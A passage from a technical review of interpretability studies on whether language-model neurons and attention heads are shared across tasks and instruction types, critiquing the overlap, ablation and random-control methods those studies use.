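Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five groups of prompts. The resulting sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 80% to 95% in 14 of the 19 models. The three lowest averages, 74% to 79%, all came from mixture-of-experts models. The researchers describe the groups as having entirely different surface content and conclude that keystone units are a property of the model rather than of particular prompts.

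The questions differ, but much of the text around them stays the same. Every MMLU prompt ends with the same request about answer format, every MATH500 prompt begins with the same sentence, and every programming prompt asks the model to write a function. The answers presumably also share function words, punctuation and phrases such as "the final answer is". A unit that responds to these would appear in all five sets. Stability across the groups is therefore good evidence against units that detect words like "chocolate", but it does little to rule out units that detect words like "the".

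The Chinese prompt is a better test because a unit must also be highly active on the answer to it. If the model answers in Chinese, English function words can't explain the unit's activity, although digits, punctuation and line breaks still could.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, came closer to ruling out both vocabulary and instructions as explanations. They gave the model a 30-token Wikipedia passage that contains no request, added random noise to the input, and ranked the model's units by how much their activations changed. They then set the units to zero in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. They found the same critical units when they used news and biography, and when they used text in English, French, German, Spanish and Chinese. In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, removing three to seven of these units reduced scores on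 seven benchmarks, including one for following instructions, to zero.

English and Chinese have almost no word forms in common, so shared vocabulary can't easily explain this result. But some of the agreement may come from the method, because noise that overwhelms the text would tend to pick out the same units whatever the text was. The noise was strong, and in the model where the team varied its strength, the number of critical units settled only at the strength they used.

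A neuron that prefers function words may do more than detect them. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct earlier text from a model's internal vector for a single token. This worked best for determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst for nouns and adjectives, so models may collect information about context at function words and punctuation. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* that function words activate the features of the context that best predict what comes next. A neuron that fires on "of" in every instruction could be helping the model collect or use context in these ways, which it must do for any text.

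### Constants, massive activations and super weights

The units that Qin and colleagues found are mostly outputs of W_down, the last matrix in the feed-forward block, so they appear to be entries in the vector that the block adds to the residual stream rather than neurons in the usual sense. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, zeroing the four critical units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 386,563, while zeroing the ten most important units of the two matrices that compute the neurons' activations raised it only to 16.5.

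Critical units may be related to massive activations, which *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes as individual values 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than is typical for their layer. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier research found them on only a few tokens and in a few fixed positions of the vector, where they act as a bias, a constant that the model adds to its calculations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the weights of one layer and finds that the vectors containing them hardly change from one input to another. Such a constant would be an extreme case of the any-text explanation.

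Massive activations also seem to be useful to the model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the information that determines their output. Massive activations formed again inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function.

Another possible connection is to super weights, single parameters in W_down whose removal can severely damage a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) finds exceptionally large activations at their positions, averaging 52 times the typical size in one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Qin and colleagues note that their critical units are in the same kind of location, but argue that these units aren't just outliers in scale, because the damage was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding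 errors but not massive activations, which would be just as large at any precision.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct evidently needs its keystone units to change from token to token. When Ji and colleagues replaced these units with their averages, all four benchmark scores were still zero. Using each unit's value at the first token of an answer didn't help either. By contrast, *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* cites earlier work in which models kept working after researchers replaced massive activations with their averages.

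Keystone units vary little relative to their average, but they can still vary more than other units in absolute terms. A unit that averages 50 and typically varies by 5 varies ten times as much as one that averages 0.5 and varies by 0.5. Scaling the keystone units' outputs up or down also did much more harm than scaling those of random units.

Keystone units are too rare to explain much of the overlap between instruction types. A list of the most active 10% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have about 45,900 entries. Even if all 90 keystone units were feed-forward neurons and appeared on every list, they would make up only 0.2% of each one. If the any-text explanation accounts for most of the overlap, the overlap must come from a much larger group of constantly active neurons. Removing just one neuron from this group would, in most cases, probably do the model little harm.

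## Whether the overlap follows the words or the task

Words and tasks usually change together. Requests for code tend to contain words like "function", and requests for summaries contain words like "article", so either the words or the tasks could determine which neurons are active. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the words and changing the task or context, or by keeping the task and changing the words. The overlap should follow the words if the vocabulary explanation is right, and the task if the shared-skill or shared-concept explanation is right. Neurons that help process any text should stay active either way, so researchers can learn little about them from these comparisons.

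### The same tokens in different subject areas

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed test with fixed words, on the neurons inside the experts of six mixture-of-experts models. They collected nine groups of 128 documents and split each group in half. Eight groups cover conversation, math, medicine and Chinese text, with one group of open-ended text and one of multiple-choice questions for each subject. The ninth group is code. The models read the documents without chat formatting, so identical chat markers couldn't create overlap.

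The team scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream:

score = √( Σ [p(t) × a(t)]² ) × ‖w_down‖

The sum runs over all tokens in the text. For each token t, a(t) is the neuron's activation and p(t) is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, or zero if that expert doesn't run. ‖w_down‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. Because of the squaring, one activation of 10 counts as much as 100 activations of 1, so this score, unlike SPARCOM's frequency rule, can select a neuron that responds strongly to one uncommon word.

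For each group, the researchers listed the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. They report overlap as the share of each list that also appears in the other, so two random lists would overlap by 6.25% on average. Lists from the two halves of one group shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model (a Jaccard overlap of 41% to 59%). Lists from different groups shared 15% to 24% (a Jaccard overlap of 8% to 13%). The two halves of a group come from the same datasets, so some of their similarity may reflect a dataset's style, as in HexaInst.

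Different groups also use different vocabulary. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues looked for token types, such as the comma, that occur in both halves of all nine groups. They found only 6 to 11 such types, depending on the model, and these make up 9% to 16% of the tokens in the documents. Since four of the 18 halves contain Chinese text, the shared types are probably mostly punctuation marks, digits and line breaks. The models still read the full documents, but only activations on the shared tokens counted toward the new scores.

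| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 71.7% | 28.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 72.7% | 30.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 72.8% | 30.1% | 90.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 75.0% | 33.0% | 82.5% |
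| Qwen1.5-MoE (chat) | 57.8% | 15.2% | 73.6% | 36.3% | 87.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74.3% | 23.7% | 85.7% | 48.2% | 73.9% |

The last column gives the gap between same-group and different-group overlap on shared tokens as a percentage of the same gap on all tokens. In OLMoE, the gap was 85.66 − 48.24 = 37.42 points on shared tokens and 74.33 − 23.68 = 50.65 points on all tokens, which gives 37.42 / 50.65 = 73.9%.

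When only shared tokens were counted, lists from the same group still matched better than lists from different groups, and most of the gap remained in all six models. If every neuron responded only to the token being read, the gap would have nearly vanished, because a comma in a medical text would activate the same neurons as a comma in a math problem. Something other than the current token must therefore affect which neurons are active.

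When only shared tokens were counted, the overlap between groups rose in every model and more than doubled in OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. If the token made no difference, the overlap would have stayed about the same. Reading the same tokens evidently makes the active neurons more alike, as the vocabulary explanation predicts.

Counting only shared tokens also raised the overlap within groups, perhaps because a handful of token types makes a more uniform sample. Adjusting for this makes the influence of words look larger. In OLMoE, different groups shared 32% as many neurons as the two halves of one group did when all tokens counted, and 56% as many when only shared tokens counted. By this relative measure, 64% to 83% of the difference remains across the six models, compared with 74% to 91% without the adjustment.

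Even the remaining difference may not come from the task. The test fixes which token types count, but not how often each one occurs. If math texts contain mostly digits and conversations mostly commas, digit detectors will dominate one list and comma detectors the other, even though each neuron responds only to the current token. The surrounding words also differ. A comma in a medical text often follows a medical term, and attention can carry information about that term to the comma. A neuron that responds to this information is sensitive to context, but it could still be responding to vocabulary rather than to the task.

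It is also unclear how much of the original 15% to 24% overlap came from shared words, because Zhou and colleagues kept the shared tokens and discarded the rest. To measure this, they would have to discard the shared tokens instead and see how far the overlap falls.

### Neurons or the router?

Three of the four models in the 2025 study of general neurons have no router, so it matters whether these differences come only from the choice of experts. If they did, the neurons inside each expert would keep the same order of importance in every group. For example, if an expert supplied 30 neurons to the math list and 20 to the code list, all 20 would appear on both lists. The expected overlap would then be the sum of the smaller number from each expert.

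For Qwen1.5-MoE, this calculation gives an average of 49%, compared with the observed 15%. The observed overlap was also well below the router-only figure in the other five models. Zhou and colleagues also scored each neuron by its typical contribution per token processed by its expert, so that experts that processed more tokens had no advantage. In Qwen1.5-MoE, overlap was then 55% within groups and 16% between them, almost the same as before. The important neurons inside an expert therefore change with the text. This makes it more likely that a similar pattern exists in models without experts, although the study didn't include any.

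### Subject and format

The two formats are closer to instruction types than the subjects are, because answering a multiple-choice question and writing freely are different kinds of task. The table compares how subject and format affect the overlap, averaged over the six models and four list sizes. The average overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

| | Same subject | Different subject |
|---|---|---|
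| Same format | 61% (open-ended), 67% (multiple choice) | 15% (open-ended), 21% (multiple choice) |
| Different format | 35% | 13% |

Zhou and colleagues report the averages for the same subject. The averages for different subjects follow from their results for individual models and the average over all 36 pairs of groups.

Subject affected overlap more than format did. Changing only the format reduced overlap to 35%, while changing only the subject reduced it to 15% or 21%. When the subjects differed, sharing the open-ended format added about 1 percentage point of overlap, and sharing the multiple-choice format added about 8. The larger increase could reflect a common skill, such as comparing options, or the similar wording and layout of the questions.

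The drop to 35% reflects changes in the sources as well as the format. For example, the open-ended math texts are math problems and solutions, but the multiple-choice group also includes general science questions. The 35% also doesn't show that neurons follow meaning, because two medical texts share medical vocabulary whatever their format. With lists of 6.25%, the medical pair of groups had the highest overlap in five models, at 41% to 52%. In OLMoE, the Chinese pair had the highest overlap, at 61%. OLMoE answers only 36% to 37% of the questions correctly on two Chinese exams with four options each, so this overlap may come more from Chinese characters than from a common understanding of the texts.

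Zhou and colleagues also switched off each group's top 10% of neurons and tested the models on matching benchmarks. Without the neurons on the code list, none of the models solved more than 0.4% of the problems on either programming benchmark. Without those on either math list, none solved more than 1.1% of the school math problems in GSM8K. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 15.9 points.

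The effect of format depended on the subject. Removing the neurons on either the open-ended or the multiple-choice math list ruined performance on written math problems. But on the Chinese multiple-choice exam C-Eval, removing the neurons on the multiple-choice list cut Qwen3.5's score from 84% to 37%, while removing those on the open-ended list cut it only to 77%. Some of the neurons the model needed for the exam therefore depended on the format or on the kind of text that came with it.

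Each list also contained neurons shared with other groups, and the models were tested only on the benchmarks that matched the removed list. Removing the code list might have ruined math performance as well. The experiment shows that the models need the neurons on these lists, but it doesn't show whether the damage comes from losing the specialized neurons or the general ones.

### One word in two contexts

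A closer comparison uses the same word with two meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa found that a shared word made neuron activations more alike than a shared meaning did, but meaning can still matter. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether meaning affects which experts the model uses. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a target word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. They asked the model to define the word in context and began its reasoning with a fixed sentence ending in that word, so the wording just before the final occurrence was the same for both senses.

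To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected the overlap for chance:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share 8 × 8 / 256 = 0.25 experts on average. If two uses of a word share four experts, the score is (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or 0.48.

In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the experts chosen for the same word in two sentences overlapped less when the word had different senses (p < 0.001). The difference was larger in the middle layers and increased with model size. The choice of experts therefore depends on more than the word, but the other words in the sentence could have caused the difference, rather than the sense itself. Two sentences that use "bank" to mean a lender probably both mention money, while a sentence about a riverbank doesn't. Olson and colleagues also caution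 that the effect may be stronger in DeepSeek-R1 because it has many more experts to choose from.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, each expert has only one hidden unit, so choosing an expert is almost the same as activating a neuron. The model chooses 4 of 1,024 experts in each of three rounds. For "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", the Jaccard overlap was 14.3% in the first two rounds and 33.3% in the third, which correspond to one and two shared experts out of four. Context changed most of the selection, but even one shared expert is far more than the average of about 0.016 expected by chance. However, this is a single pair of phrases in a model with about 80 million parameters. There is no comparison with a second phrase about a riverbank, so any other change in wording might have had the same effect.

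Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, examined much longer contexts. They had models solve each problem 64 times, then compared which experts ran when the model produced a particular token. For a Qwen model, they used the marker that ends a response and compared solutions to ten problems. Fewer than 5% of the closest routing matches paired solutions to different problems. For gpt-oss, they used the marker that opens the final answer and compared low, medium and high reasoning effort on a set of competition math problems. Fewer than 1% of the closest matches paired solutions from different effort levels.

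Changing the reasoning effort is closer to changing an instruction than the other tests, since the problems stay the same and the model is only set to reason more or less. However, Chen and colleagues recorded the routing as the model predicted the marker, while it was still processing the previous token. At the end of a response, that token may be part of the answer and differ from problem to problem. This is less of a problem for gpt-oss because its marker is three tokens long, so the model is processing earlier parts of the marker when it predicts the second and third tokens.

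### The same task with different prompts

The prompts "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" both call for the answer "Tokyo". The first describes the task, the second gives examples of it, and the only word they share is "Japan". Two studies compared such prompts on similar sets of simple tasks, looking at attention heads rather than neurons. Both included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether the model represents the task in the same way for both kinds of prompt.

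Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used function vectors, which other researchers had developed for prompts with examples. The method first averages each head's output at the last token over many prompts that the model answers correctly. It then takes prompts with scrambled examples, such as "England: Seoul; Korea: London; Japan:", and replaces one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's effect is

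effect = P(Tokyo, with the head's output replaced) − P(Tokyo, without the replacement)

The method keeps the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model can make the model perform the task without a description or useful examples.

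Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions by replacing the scrambled examples with uninformative text. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so they carry usable information about the task. But the method picked out mostly different heads for instructions than for examples. The two top-20 lists shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after instruction training. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about 0.4 on average, and four shared heads is about ten times that.

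Two things limit what the small overlap can show. Individual heads had smaller effects for instructions than for examples, which suggests that the model processes instructions using more heads. If so, a list of 20 may omit many relevant ones. The comparison prompts also differed, since scrambled examples keep the format of the task while unrelated text does not.

Other results suggest partial sharing. Function vectors were generally better when they combined the heads found with instructions and the average outputs recorded with examples than when they used the reverse combination. The instruction heads therefore carry some information about the task when the model sees examples. Adding both kinds of function vector usually helped more than adding one, but in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so the gain in those models may not mean that each kind contributes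 something new.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out another kind of common representation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a candidate in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They converted each head's output into scores for words, much as a model does with its final vector. Some heads' outputs corresponded to words that describe the task. For both prompts about Japan, the top-scoring word for head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was "cities".

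The prompt with examples doesn't contain "city" or "capital", so the head can't be copying either word from it. Similarly, for "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:", some heads produced "reverse" and "opposite". The model must have inferred how the words in each pair are related. This is good evidence against a simple vocabulary explanation for these heads.

Yang and colleagues call a head a lexical task head if, for at least 10% of the prompts of one style, at least one of its top ten words is on a list of words for the task. The two styles shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. The criterion is fairly lenient, and using the same word list for both styles favors heads that appear in both. Activation patching was a more demanding test.

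For that test, they averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, scaled the averages up and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and the effect was similar whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs of the same heads on a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have this effect. The heads therefore carry specific information about the task, and this information is similar for both styles of prompt. But for some tasks, the heads account for only a small part of the model's performance.

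Yang and colleagues also kept the symbols nearly the same and changed the apparent task. The model saw pairs of numbers with one number selected from each:

| Prompt | Examples | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | [2, 5] → 2, [3, 4] → 4 | select the even number |
| Ambiguous | [2, 5] → 2, [4, 3] → 4 | select the even number or the first number |

The examples differ only in the order of 3 and 4. On new pairs, the model selected the even number 94% of the time after the clear examples and never after the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous examples also activated fewer of the heads that the researchers associate with even numbers and more of those they associate with "first". The evidence about the even-number heads is limited because their top words include "pair" and "two", which could simply describe the lists. Still, reordering two numbers changed which heads represented a task.

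### How both results can be true

Davidson and colleagues selected heads with large effects on the answer, while Yang and colleagues selected heads whose output describes the task in words. When Yang's team compared their heads with the top 20 function-vector heads for example-based prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets were largely separate. A model can therefore use different heads to recognize a task from a description and from examples, and also have heads that name the task in either case.

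When Yang and colleagues strengthened the lexical task heads, more of the heads that retrieve facts about Japan produced the right answer. The lexical task heads may therefore help the model select the capital from the other things it associates with the country. The model probably works out the task differently in the two styles, since one prompt states the task and the other leaves the model to infer it.

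Neither result applies directly to neurons, because tasks share large components such as attention heads more easily than they share single neurons. A head can also add different vectors for different inputs. For example, head 25 in layer 16 produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's manufacturer. A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, so a neuron that promotes "cities" can't switch to promoting "companies" as the head does.

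Two tasks could therefore share a head but use different neurons to process its output. Conversely, two prompts for the same task could rely on different heads early on but activate the same neurons later, once the model has identified the task. Feed-forward neurons in later layers can read what the lexical task heads add to the residual stream, so some of these neurons probably respond to the task under both styles of prompt, though neither study tested this.

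### What remains open for instruction types

None of these experiments kept the words fixed while changing a request from, say, classification to summarization. The groups that Zhou and colleagues compared differ mainly in subject, and the documents in them contain much more than requests. A neuron could respond differently to medicine and math but equally to "classify this patient's symptoms" and "summarize this patient's symptoms". That neuron would look specialized in their study but general in one that compared types of instruction.

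The gap that persists on shared tokens also concerns neurons that differ between groups, not the general neurons that groups have in common. The overlap figures don't show whether general neurons reflect shared instruction processing or shared vocabulary.

The tasks in the attention-head studies are much narrower than instruction types. Most have answers of a word or two, and Yang and colleagues note that their findings may not extend to tasks without a simple verbal description. Summarization is easy to name, but summarizing a court ruling may require different skills from summarizing a football match.

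The choice of comparison text also matters. Davidson and colleagues compared instructions with text sampled from the model, with passages from Wikipedia, and with instructions for other tasks. Only the last tends to cancel out anything the model uses to recognize instructions in general. The three comparisons gave similar lists of heads, though one differed somewhat from the other two.

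## What breaks when shared neurons are switched off

Overlap shows which neurons several tasks share, but not whether the model needs them for those tasks. Researchers can test that by switching the shared neurons off. If these neurons help the model follow instructions, it should get worse at following instructions and stay about as good at everything else. To check that other abilities remain, researchers have to measure something that involves no instruction, such as how well the damaged model predicts the text of an encyclopedia article.

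| What gets worse | What the result favors |
|---|---|
| Every instructed task and ordinary text | The neurons serve language in general |
| Every instructed task, but not ordinary text | The neurons do something that instructions require |
| A few related tasks | The neurons perform a skill that those tasks share |
| Almost nothing | The neurons are idle, or other parts of the model compensate |

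If switching off the shared neurons hurts performance on every task, the neurons matter, but not necessarily for processing instructions, because a model that can no longer write a sentence would also fail every task. Only a loss confined to instructed tasks favors an instruction function. Even then, some of the loss may come from small errors that build up in long answers.

Ablation is a poor test of the vocabulary explanation. A neuron that detects words can be essential to a task or contribute nothing to it, so the explanation is compatible with all four results.

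### When every score falls to zero

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, looked for units that text-only math models share with models that also take images as input. They treated each row or column of a weight matrix as a unit, in both attention and feed-forward blocks, and kept those that mattered on math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B shared 4,703 of these units, or 74.5% of the units kept for either model. When the team zeroed the shared units in three vision-language models, every benchmark score fell to zero. Removing the same number of random units did much less damage.

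Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared units are "both necessary and specific" to multi-step inference. The results support "necessary" but not "specific". One of the benchmarks, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, which takes little multi-step inference. The models normally scored 86% to 91%, but 0% without the shared units. As when Ji and colleagues removed keystone units, the score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers to anything.

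### Seven tasks and seven models

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (2024), Song and colleagues concluded that a model uses different neurons for different tasks. They located candidate neurons for eight public tasks, then suppressed and amplified them to check that performance changed. Later studies have paid more attention to the neurons that tasks share. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) excluded these shared neurons and found that the rest mainly affected the task they were identified for. It also distinguishes neurons that support a task from "bad" ones that hinder it. Removing a group that contains both could therefore leave performance almost unchanged even if each neuron matters.

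Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of this kind in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They used seven tasks: multiple-choice questions on Chinese, US and Swiss law, plus school math, medical exams, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they ranked neurons by attribution to the correct answer (activation times gradient), set the top 0.5% to zero and tested the model on new examples.

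Performance on a task usually collapsed when the neurons on that task's own list were switched off. Qwen3-14B's score on school math fell from 86.4% to 0.2%, compared with 84.7% when random neurons were switched off. Such drops are expected, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* left same-task tests out of its ablations across 46 tasks because they would trivially show an effect. The effects on the other six tasks are more informative.

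| Model | Units on each list | Units on all seven lists | Other tasks after removal of one whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) | nearly all collapse |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) | nearly all collapse |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) | nearly all collapse, except with the math list |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) | nearly all collapse, except with the math and US law lists |
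| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) | mostly unaffected |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7%) | mostly unaffected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | mostly unaffected |

If the lists overlapped only by chance, no unit would be on all seven. Onami and colleagues then kept the shared units and removed only the rest of each list. In all seven models, accuracy now fell mainly on the task that the list came from. They infer that some models contain neurons with a general role in all tasks and others specific to one task.

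This inference is reasonable for the two Qwen3 models. Sparing only 6% of the units on a list was enough to preserve performance on the other tasks, so those units must have contributed a great deal to the collapse.

The inference is weaker for Llama. Its math list contains all 2,055 shared units, since a unit counts as shared only if it is on every list. Yet the other six tasks still worked after the whole math list was removed. Removing the shared units therefore can't be enough to break those tasks, and seems to break them only when certain other units are removed too. The same argument applies to Olmo. In Gemma-3-12B, removing any of the lists removes all 1,310 shared units, and the other tasks mostly still work, even though each of those units ranks among the most influential for every task.

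Sparing the shared units also shortens the list, from 5,570 to 3,515 units in Llama, and the list's length affects the results considerably. Removing the top 1% of units reduced performance to nearly zero on all tasks. When only the top 0.3% were removed, some lists became selective even with no shared units spared, including the lists for Swiss law and physical common sense in Qwen3-8B. A fair comparison for Llama would spare 2,055 randomly chosen units from the list instead, but the study doesn't include one. It also doesn't test removing the shared units alone.

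The list lengths match a count that includes the query, key and value channels of the attention blocks, which aren't neurons in the usual sense. This count also includes each feed-forward neuron twice, once for each factor of its gated activation. Llama has 458,752 feed-forward neurons and 196,608 attention channels, which gives 2 × 458,752 + 196,608 = 1,114,112 units, and 0.5% of this is 5,570. Llama's influential units were concentrated in the query and key channels. Removing the shared units shifted the lists for four of the seven tasks towards feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, so a large part of the shared group was probably in attention.

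The study also has no test on ordinary text. Translation is the closest task, but it too involves following an instruction. Even in the Qwen3 models, then, the shared neurons could be specific to processing instructions, or they could process language in general.

### Why GPT-OSS-20B has no shared units

The zero for GPT-OSS-20B has two likely explanations other than that a mixture-of-experts model can do without general neurons. The first is that the analysis must have merged the experts in some way or left most of them out. Its list of 1,305 units at 0.5% implies about 261,000 units in total, whereas the model has about 2.2 million neurons (24 layers of 32 experts with 2,880 neurons each).

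The other reason is that a single unusual task can leave no units that are shared by every task. The units for physical common sense barely overlapped with those for other tasks, while the lists for law, math and medicine overlapped substantially. Units that appear on several of those lists still count as general, even if they are missing from the list for physical common sense.

The model barely functioned on the unusual task. It scored 11.2% on common-sense questions with two options, where guessing would score 50%. Removing random units raised the score to 38.9%, and removing the units that supposedly mattered most raised it to 23.1%. Scores on medicine and on Chinese and US law also rose after random removal. These scores probably depended mostly on how often the model gave its answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. Gemma-4-E4B has the same problem on the common-sense task,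 where it normally scored 0.8%. A score that low can hardly fall, so the "unaffected" result for that task means very little.

### Four tasks on the same pictures

Different tasks usually come with different material, but *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) used the same 12,000 photographs for four tasks and changed only the instruction and the text that goes with it. The tasks were to answer a question about the picture, read text in it, write a caption, or judge whether a given caption matched. The study examined ordinary feed-forward neurons in two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which combine a language model with an image encoder.

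The team first found the attention heads that mattered most for each task. They then measured how strongly each neuron pushed the output towards the correct answer:

push = activation × (w_down · u)

Here w_down is the neuron's output vector and u is the direction that makes the words of the correct answer more likely. A neuron scored highly if its push weakened when the researchers disabled an important head. They took the top 1% of neurons for each task and grouped them by which of the four lists they were on.

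The table shows how much of its normal score each task lost when the team switched a group off. The first figure in each cell is for LLaVA and the second for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Task | Most damaging shared group | Loss without that group | Loss without neurons on all four lists | Loss without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | questions and matching | 10.7%, 26.0% | 1.4%, 4.1% | 0.2%, 1.3% |
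| Reading text | questions and reading | 9.8%, 12.5% | 0.2%, 3.9% | 0.8%, 1.7% |
| Captions | questions, reading and captions | 14.3%, 16.1% | 3.9%, 5.3% | −1.1%, 2.3% |
| Matching | questions and matching | 6.3%, 3.4% | 1.2%, 1.0% | 0.1%, 0.4% |

Of the shared groups, the neurons on all four lists never caused the most damage when switched off. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks depend on several partly shared groups, most of them connected to question answering, rather than on one universal network. The same pattern appeared on other image collections, where switching off the four-task group caused a loss of 0.6% to 3%.

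In a further experiment, the researchers covered any writing in the photographs and asked for captions again with the same instruction. In LLaVA, the loss from removing the neurons shared by questions, reading and captions fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, while the loss from removing those shared only by questions and captions rose from 5% to 11%. Since the instruction hadn't changed, the first of these partly shared groups must have been largely processing the writing in the pictures.

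The four-task neurons may still be important. The groups differ in size, and the losses aren't adjusted for that, so a small loss may come from a small group. The most damaging group for each task is also chosen for having the largest loss of the seven, which slightly exaggerates its lead.

A bigger limitation is that the ranking favors neurons that directly promote the words of the answer. The answers included "cat", the brand name on a shoe, a full sentence and "Yes". A neuron that recognizes a request and passes this on to later layers might not directly promote any of them, and would then be missing from the lists.

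The clearest traces of the instruction appeared in neurons that served only one task. In one example, the neurons specific to reading text promoted words such as "transcribe" and "text", while those shared with question answering promoted pieces of the word in the picture. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that models process instructions mainly in the neurons that tasks share.

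### Sharing a component without sharing its function

Two tasks can use the same part of a model for different purposes, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, demonstrated in GPT-2 small. For each of several simple tasks, they found a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated

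faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the whole model's performance on normal input and b′ is its performance on corrupted input. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it preserves nothing. The team divided each result by the score of the task's own circuit, to make the tasks comparable.

The components of every pair of tasks had a Jaccard overlap of at least about 0.25, yet for most pairs, one task's circuit was almost useless on the other. Moderate overlap was a poor predictor of whether one task's circuit would work on another. The circuits for naming a capital city's country and for naming an item's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Two versions of a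 number task had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each version's circuit worked well on the other.

Over all pairs, overlap and faithfulness were still strongly correlated, at 0.86, so very low and very high overlaps are informative. Overlaps in the middle of the range are less informative, because the result depends on which components the tasks share as well as how many.

Hanna and colleagues studied large components in a small model. Single neurons are less flexible than these components, but later layers can still use a neuron's output differently in different tasks.

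*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the circuits that models use when they grade answers. In the larger models, the circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily in their components but less in the connections between them. The paper attributes this to larger models having many equivalent routes for the same work. If that is right, the degree of overlap alone can't prove whether a model handles two tasks alike or differently.

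### Which random neurons make a fair comparison

Nearly all of these studies compare the shared units with random ones, but the random units often differ in other ways too. Onami and colleagues drew their random units uniformly from the whole model. In Llama, about 82% of such a draw would come from the feed-forward blocks, whereas the influential units were mostly in attention. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of being influential with the effect of being in attention. Cui and colleagues did better by drawing random units from the same layers and modules as the units they were testing.

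Random removal wasn't always harmless either. In Llama it cut accuracy on Swiss law from 35% to 9.8%, but raised accuracy on Chinese law from 25% to 46.4%. The spread across several random draws would show how much of this is noise. Wang and colleagues averaged ten draws, but they matched the number of neurons only to the group whose removal did the most damage, so the four-task group has no random control of the same size.

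Studies often select general neurons for being active, so zeroing them could do more damage than zeroing random neurons simply because it removes more output. Suppose that a general neuron has an average activation of 2 and a random neuron has one of 0.1, with output vectors of equal length. Zeroing the general neuron then removes 20 times as much output, on average, as zeroing the random one.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes controls for this problem, developed for whole blocks of an image model. They disturb the model by the same amount and in the same position as the ablation, but are unrelated to what the block computed. One keeps the size of each value and flips signs at random. If a similar disturbance to the general neurons did as much harm as zeroing them, the harm from zeroing would be weak evidence about what they compute.

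### When zero is an extreme value

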